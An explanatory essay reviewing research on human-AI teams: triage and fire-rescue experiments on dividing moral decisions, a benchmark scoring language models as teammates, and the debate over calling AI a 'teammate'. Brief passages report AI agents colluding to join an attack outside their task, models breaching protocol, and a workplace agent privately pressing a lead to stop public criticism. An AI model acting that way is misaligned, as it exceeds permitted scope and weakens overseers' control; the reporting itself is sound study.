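Seven healthcare professionals tried different ways of dividing such decisions in a simulated pandemic, as van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues report in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021). They had to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The professionals handled 16 patients alone and then a new set of patients with each of three designs, which the researchers selected from earlier work, *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*:

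- Decision support: the AI estimated survival chances and recommended care, and the professional decided.
- Dynamic division of cases: the AI kept the routine patients and passed on those who raised a moral conflict. The professional could change the division.
- Supervised autonomy: the AI decided about every patient, using values the professional had stated beforehand. The professional could watch but not intervene.

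Five of the seven ranked decision support first, mainly because they felt in complete control. They found the work stressful, but most said they could cope with the time pressure.

When the professionals divided the patients with the AI, the work went faster. One deliberately left patients to the AI so that they would receive care sooner. But the professionals and the AI still shared the same beds, and most professionals found it hard to keep an overview because the AI might fill the last intensive care bed while they were considering another patient. They felt they had to watch the AI's patients as well as their own.

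Six of the seven professionals liked supervised autonomy least. They didn't feel in control of the AI's decisions or responsible for them, even when they thought it was following their stated values. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions about three other patients. The professionals mostly didn't read the explanations in the other designs either, though they said afterwards that the explanations were useful.

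However, a feeling of control can be misleading. When the AI's advice differed from their own opinion, many of the professionals took this as a reason to change their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts who had chosen as if beds were unlimited. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis, found that participants in a similar triage task did not correct for an AI adviser's bias.

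Seven people are too few to establish which design is best. They all tried the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their opinions. The results come mainly from interviews and don't show which design led to better decisions. Supervised autonomy lacked a veto, and the one professional who favoured it wanted one added. The others may have objected less to the AI's independence than to being unable to intervene.

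### The values inside a triage score

The last two designs used a simple formula. Van der Waa and colleagues gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. Each professional had said whether age, profession, gender and having children should count, and in which direction. Each factor that counted added or subtracted 0.25 points. A patient with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care.

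Suppose a professional gives priority to parents and people under 60. A 40-year-old mother with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A severely ill 70-year-old man without children scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If only one intensive care bed is left, the AI that divides cases passes both patients to the professional, while the autonomous AI gives the bed to whichever patient comes first.

The professional chose which factors should count, but the researchers chose how much each factor counted and how to break a tie, and the researchers' choices determine who gets the bed.

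### Later trials

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested the same three designs with 21 people who had no medical background, this time in random order. A medical expert judged that 54% of the decisions followed the guidelines. Compliance was highest when the person and the AI divided the patients, and second highest with decision support. With supervised autonomy, compliance was not significantly higher than when people worked alone. Yet participants' ratings of their control did not differ significantly between the designs, so asking people whether they feel in control may not reveal which design works better.

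The expert judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were left. Some participants put a severely ill but fit patient in an ordinary ward to save an intensive care bed for someone sicker. This could count as a violation under the expert's standard, even if it helped the patients as a group.

The experiment also tested whether people can state their values in advance. Participants said whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who got a scarce bed, but their answers had no measurable relationship with their decisions. The researchers suspect that direct questions don't make people reflect deeply enough, and suggest using dialogue or concrete situations instead.

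The measure may also be flawed, because the autonomous AI's decisions scored slightly below zero even though these values were built into its formula. A score of 1 meant full agreement with the values, and −1 meant the opposite. Either way, a few survey questions are a poor basis for letting an AI allocate beds.

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), 72 people worked with an AI in a simulated fire. The AI estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using a formula based on other people's ratings. It handed the decision to the participant if the score was above 3.5 in one version, or above 5.0 in a more autonomous one. Participants could take decisions back from the AI or return them to it.

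People had more moral trust in the less autonomous version and agreed more with how it divided the decisions. But they were not good at correcting the more autonomous one. In the researchers' earlier survey, people became uncomfortable with an AI deciding when the score was above about 4.2, so participants should have taken back decisions that scored between 4.2 and 5.0. They did so only 27% of the time. Only about half of them noticed any difference between the versions, although the less autonomous one handed over 71% of decisions and the other 19%. They took back more decisions when the AI described the possible consequences of each option.

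The formula also made a moral question depend on a technical reading. With one victim and an unknown fire source, the decision whether to put out the fire or evacuate the injured person first scored 4.2 if smoke was spreading fast and 2.0 if it was spreading slowly. The less autonomous AI would hand the decision to a person in fast smoke but keep it in slow smoke, so mistaking fast smoke for slow could prevent a person from deciding. A robot in the rubble could similarly fail to recognise a survivor's refusal and never pass the decision to a medic.

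### The costs of depending on one another

Exchanges between teammates take time, but a useful check can save more time than it takes. In the hose task, the operator paused the robot's movements about nine times in each run and corrected them about seven times. The team still saved more time over the whole competition than all but two of the nine teams in the published results. A rescue allows fewer repeated attempts, so a service would need to time these exchanges in exercises, including how long a medic takes to understand a case before answering.

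A decision is hardest to hand over to a person who has had little to do. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) describe a commander whose drones patrol around a military base. The drones normally plan their own flights and choose what to report, so the commander has little work and only a rough idea of what is happening. When the drones detect something unusual, the commander must quickly understand the situation and decide what to do. A medic who gets only the moral dilemmas from a team faces the same difficulty. The robot could reduce it by regularly updating a short list of who is waiting and which beds or routes are still free.

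People may also lose skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in 1983 that automation often takes over routine work and leaves people the hardest cases, for which they need the most practice. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported some evidence of this loss of skill in medicine. Doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, but in only 22% of those they later did without it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

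Nobody has shown that moral judgment declines in the same way, and the triage experiments were far too short to test it. But a medic who sees only dilemmas may lose a sense of what an ordinary case looks like. A service could have medics handle some routine cases without AI, though this would slow work on those shifts.

Interdependence can make a team more fragile or more robust. Suppose a robot is available 95% of the time and a responder 90% of the time, and their availability is independent. If a step requires both, the team can do it only 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90). If either can do it alone, the team can do it 99.5% of the time, because the step fails only when both are unavailable.

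Backup abilities can therefore be worth keeping even if the team rarely uses them. In the hose task, the operator positioned the robot's arms with a simple visual tool 99% of the time and controlled individual joints the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues report that without joint control they would have failed three of the five runs.

No backup can replace the survivor's own consent, so the team has to agree beforehand what the robot will do if it loses contact with the medic. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend such agreements for teams that hunt sea mines, since underwater vehicles often can't communicate with their ship. The rescue robot might keep searching and control bleeding, but not begin an amputation that a conscious survivor has not accepted. The responders also need a plan in case the robot breaks down. It could regularly send them a record of each survivor's position, wishes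 and treatment, including when it tightened a tourniquet, so another rescuer could take over.

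## Whether an AI can be a teammate

Even if a rescue robot met all five requirements, the responders could disagree about whether it was a teammate or a tool. Computer scientists have disagreed about this since the 1960s. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* traces the disagreement to two pioneers of interactive computing. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that would take part in decisions, while Douglas Engelbart wanted it to extend the abilities of a person who stayed in control.

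In November 2026, ten researchers argued at BritCHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, that the choice between tool and teammate mixes up three questions. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from the German research centre where two of them work, describes three perspectives:

- Functional: what the system does, and how independently it does it.
- Experiential: how people see the system, and how this affects their behaviour.
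- Normative: what role the system should have, how much control people should keep, and who is accountable.

A triage program might do much of a nurse's work, and nurses might think of it as a colleague, but that wouldn't mean the program should have a nurse's legal duties. Although the paper reports no new experiments, the distinction between these questions is useful because people easily take evidence about one as an answer to another. For example, if medics enjoy working with a robot, that doesn't show that it will notice their mistakes.

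### What language models can do in a team

Sean Wu and colleagues tested the functional question with the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which they describe in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. It has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight dimensions of teamwork. The researchers based the tasks on sources such as aviation accident reports, clinical cases and records of negotiations. Each task has three versions:

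1. Alone: the model has all the facts and works by itself.
2. Baseline: the model works in a small team where everyone behaves well.
3. Test: one teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or keeping back an important fact.

The researchers score a model only on tasks it can solve alone, so a failure in the test should reflect poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. The difficult teammate follows a script of fixed lines, and the other teammates are AI models. Other language models label each message from the model under test, for example as complying or challenging, and the label determines the difficult teammate's next line. A program checks the outcome at the end.

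Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of the 18 models, with 82.2 out of 100 when set to reason at length and 76.6 at its default setting. Every model scored 20 to 47 points lower when a teammate caused a problem. The table shows the default scores of five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Dimension of teamwork | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | 100 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | 93–98 |
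| Sharing and seeking information | 74–94 |
| Keeping the team on track | 67–94 |
| Taking over and repairing another model's work | 64–98 |
| Taking initiative | 54–87 |
| Emotional intelligence (bringing back an upset colleague) | 37–56 |
| Handling conflict | 8–30 |

In the conflict tasks, the model divides resources with a teammate, and the best deal is the one that has the highest combined value for both sides. In one task, two groups of campers share food, water and firewood, and the other group's leader claims the water and firewood for a sick grandfather. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points. When the leader threatened to walk away, it accepted a split worth 37.

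The leading models found the best deal in 100% of runs when working alone. With a normal teammate they found it in 84% of runs, and with one who pressured them, in only 14%. They lost little by giving in, since their deals were still worth 95% of the maximum on average. Longer reasoning made models better at taking initiative and dealing with upset colleagues, but it also made them give in more often.

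These results suggest that the models hold firm when a request is clearly unsafe but give in when interests conflict, which happens in most ethical decisions. Across all 18 models, in 86% of the conflict runs where a model gave in, it had objected at least once beforehand. A commander who insists after a robot objects to leaving someone behind could therefore mistake its agreement for a sign that the objection was weak.

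However, the benchmark's definition of the best deal is itself a moral standard. It is based on the total value to both sides, so a model that gives up points to help a sick man scores lower, although many people would call that generous.

A model with a high safety score can still show bad judgment. In a resuscitation task, a surgeon asked the model to shock a patient who had a guide wire in a vein. Three of the leading models refused, but in 89% of their runs they then ordered the wire removed so they could give the shock, which the team's protocol also forbids. Two of them did the same when nobody was pressing for the shock.

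Models that failed to take initiative had usually not noticed that anyone needed help. In one task, a colleague's surgery list puts a man with a latex allergy fourth, but under the unit's rules he should go first. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list and had him moved, while GPT-6 Astra never opened it. In an earlier round of tests, three models took initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day but 72% on a busy one. A rescue would presumably be more like the busy day.

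The main limitation is that a script, not people, played the teammates. A script treats every model alike, but a real colleague might offer a new argument, misunderstand or change their mind. The researchers compared the models' results on six tasks with those from studies of people. On three of the tasks, the models succeeded in every run, more often than the people had. But the instructions and settings did not fully match those of the human studies, some of which were small.

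Scoring only tasks that a model can solve alone also leaves out an important teamwork skill, recognising when a task is beyond you and handing it over. The benchmark can't show whether people do better work with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one.

Cooperation is not always good. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so even though they recognised that it was outside their task. The evaluator METR attributed their behaviour partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

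### How people experience an AI teammate

People can feel that they are in a team with a very simple machine. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told some of their 56 participants that they and a computer depended on each other. This was enough to make those participants feel part of a team with the computer, although desktop computers of the time had hardly any of the abilities in the five requirements.

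In *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (2018), Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons define "teammate-likeness" as the extent to which a person sees a machine as a teammate rather than a tool. Their model divides this perception into six beliefs: that the machine can act for itself, that it means well, that it and the person depend on each other, that it builds a relationship beyond the task, that it communicates richly, and that it understands the work as the person does.

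Most of these resemble the five requirements, but they are beliefs about the machine and may be false. For example, a robot that says "I'm right behind you" could seem to share a responder's understanding of the building even though it has lost its position on the map.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) distinguishes how cooperative an AI seems during one task from the sense of being in a team with it, which can develop as people work with it repeatedly. Most experiments are too short to observe this sense developing.

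The 48 students in *Out of sync* worked for five weeks with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which decided for itself when to join the discussion. Nine teams had a version that questioned quick agreement. The other eight had a supportive version that encouraged quiet members and pointed out contributions that others had ignored, but was not allowed to propose solutions.

Students rated the supportive AI as less helpful in every session analysed, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet in their spoken reflections they used words such as "teammate" more often than students with the questioning AI did. Students therefore seem to judge whether an AI is useful separately from whether it is like a teammate. The word counts are weak evidence that they saw it as a teammate, though, because a student who says "it isn't really a teammate" also uses the word.

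At first, students with the supportive AI rated their team's collaboration lower than the other students did, but by the last session they rated it higher. The AI may have helped them include one another. But they may also have bonded over their irritation with it, since the teams that found their AI least helpful improved the most. Every team had an AI, so we can't tell from the study how teams without one would have developed.

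Students' opinions of the AI's helpfulness depended on how much it said in each session, not on how much they had trusted AI beforehand. If a rescue service asks its responders to rate a robot after each exercise, the ratings might therefore mainly reflect how much the robot said.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a study of working teams at Google. For five months, more than 20 teams had an AI called Team Agent in their chats and documents. It answered requests but also acted without being asked, and its developers had told it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate. The researchers interviewed 17 employees.

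Employees were sharply divided over the AI. One said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Another team gave the AI a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". After an engineering lead publicly told the AI to stop talking, it privately asked the lead not to give such feedback in public. One colleague was impressed and concluded that it had feelings. Others disliked its jokes, emojis and praise.

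The interviews came from a single technology company and can't show how common each view is. But they suggest that a friendly manner will not make everyone accept an AI as a teammate. Acceptance could be dangerous in a rescue, because a responder who sees a robot as a fallen colleague might go back into a building for it.

### The case against calling an AI a teammate

Clifford Nass, one of the researchers behind the 1996 experiment, argued with Victoria Groom in 2007 that robots would probably fail as teammates. Their argument was about what robots lack, so it is consistent with the experiment, which was about what people feel. Groom and Nass thought that without humanlike mental models and a sense of self, robots might be untrustworthy and people would reject them. They recommended having people and robots make up for each other's weaknesses, rather than putting a robot in a human's place.

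The point about mental models is now somewhat weaker, because leading language models asked what their teammate needed in 99% of runs in the conflict tasks. The point about the self is harder to answer. A medic who stays with a trapped survivor while the building shifts risks her life, and her colleagues trust her partly for that reason. Nobody has shown that the robot has anything to lose by staying just as long.

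The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because of how it affects design. He prefers "supertool", and argues that a system can be highly automated while its user keeps a high degree of control. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings. In his view, designers who aim for a teammate waste effort imitating human conversation and obscure the fact that people are responsible. A designer building a tool would give the commander a live map, a clear preview of each action and a reliable way to stop it.

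Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson take the argument further, according to CASSIS's *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a summary from a research centre at the University of Bonn. Their case has four steps:

1. Collaborators have a similar status, which means that they are capable of comparable intentions, moral agency or moral responsibility, or at least behave as if they were.
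2. An AI may choose how to reach a goal, but people choose the goal, and their interests may differ from those of the people who work with it.
3. At work, the AI usually belongs to the employer, so it extends the power of capital rather than joining the workforce.
4. Calling it a co-worker hides this, so respect for human dignity and transparency may require a sharp line between real and false peers.

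Suppose managers have told a hospital's AI to free up beds, so it keeps suggesting that nurses send patients home early. Nurses who think of the AI as a colleague may take the suggestion as a clinical opinion. They are more likely to ask who set its goals if they think of it as the hospital's tool.

### Two replies

One reply is that "teammate" can describe a job without implying equality. *The Cybernetic Teammate* uses the word this way to describe an AI at Procter & Gamble that supplied some of what a second person would have contributed. An AI can do that without moral agency, and human teams also include members of very different status. This reply counters the first step of Evans, Robbins and Bryson's argument but not the other three. Even if "teammate" only describes a job, the nurses still need to know whose goals the AI is pursuing.

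The other reply is that "tool" is misleading too, because people expect a tool to do nothing until they use it, which hides how much the machine does on its own initiative. At Google, Team Agent tagged a vice president in 16 software bugs and sent a team the link to a colleague's unfinished poster, though nobody had asked it to. Qadri and colleagues argue that "teammate" has the opposite fault, since it suggests a symmetry that does not exist. They prefer to call such an AI a non-human actor in the organisation. *“Collaborating” with AI* proposes "counterpart" instead.

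Shneiderman could answer that a tool that bothers a vice president is a bad tool, and that its designers should remove its initiative. That would work in an office but less well in the rubble, because a robot without any initiative can do nothing once it loses contact.

The second step of Evans, Robbins and Bryson's argument, that people choose a machine's goals, also needs qualifying, because a reward-seeking model may pursue something nobody wanted. But this strengthens their warning, since responders have even less reason to treat a machine as a peer if nobody is sure what it is pursuing.

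People have to judge some human and AI actions in combination, whether or not they call the AI a teammate. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* points out that the human and the AI can each act correctly while the combination of their actions is wrong. For example, a robot and a medic might each give a survivor a safe dose of morphine, and the two doses together might stop her breathing. The paper concludes that designers should make sure each party can monitor what the other does.

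### Disputes about words and disputes about design

Two people who disagree about whether a robot is a "teammate" could each write down what it may do without asking, who can stop it, who chose its goals and who will answer for the result. If their answers match, they disagree only about the word; otherwise, they want different kinds of robot.

Calling an AI a teammate can also change how an organisation works. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) imagines a factory where an AI warns that a machine may need repair. If the staff treated the AI as a teammate, it would join their meeting, justify its warning and discuss what to do. The staff would oversee it by arguing with it, and they would negotiate which powers to give it, such as the power to arrange the repair. This would save them from passing on their experience separately. It could also weaken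 oversight, because people readily defer to advice that seems sensible.

An experiment could separate the effect of calling an AI a teammate from the effect of having it act like one. Four groups of medics would work with the same AI on cases with known answers. The researchers would call it a tool in two groups and a teammate in the other two. Under each name, the AI would volunteer information in one group and wait for questions in the other. If the name made no difference, designers could ignore it.

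If the name did matter, its effect on the team's accuracy would depend on which advice it led medics to accept. In the earlier formula, 80 + 17*g* − 12*b*, *g* is the share of good advice the medic accepts and *b* is the share of bad advice. If the word "teammate" raised *b* by 20 percentage points, it would have to raise *g* by more than about 14 points to improve accuracy (12 × 20 ÷ 17 ≈ 14).

Researchers could settle how firmly an AI should hold to an objection in a similar way, but they would need human teammates who are sometimes right. In the benchmark's conflict tasks, the teammate who applies pressure is always asking for a worse deal, so a model could do well by never yielding. But in a rescue, a commander who overrules the robot may know that a gas main has just broken. A fair test would have the commander insist equally forcefully with and without a good reason, and measure whether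 the AI yields only when the commander gives one.

How much initiative an AI should have probably depends on the task and the AI's record. Qadri and colleagues recommend increasing it in stages as the AI earns trust, and stating clearly where the AI stands in the hierarchy. One of their participants compared the AI to an intern taking orders from nine people. A rescue service could first let its robot propose search routes, then let it choose routes within a marked area, and only later let it search out of contact. At each stage, the service would compare the robot's useful actions with its harmful ones.

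Experiments can't answer some of the normative questions. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for any damage they caused. A government could grant this status without showing that a robot understands anything, as governments already do for companies. But the owner might then use the robot to avoid liability, and someone would still owe the survivor an explanation. Researchers could ask survivors whether they would accept this arrangement, but legislators would have to decide whether it was fair.
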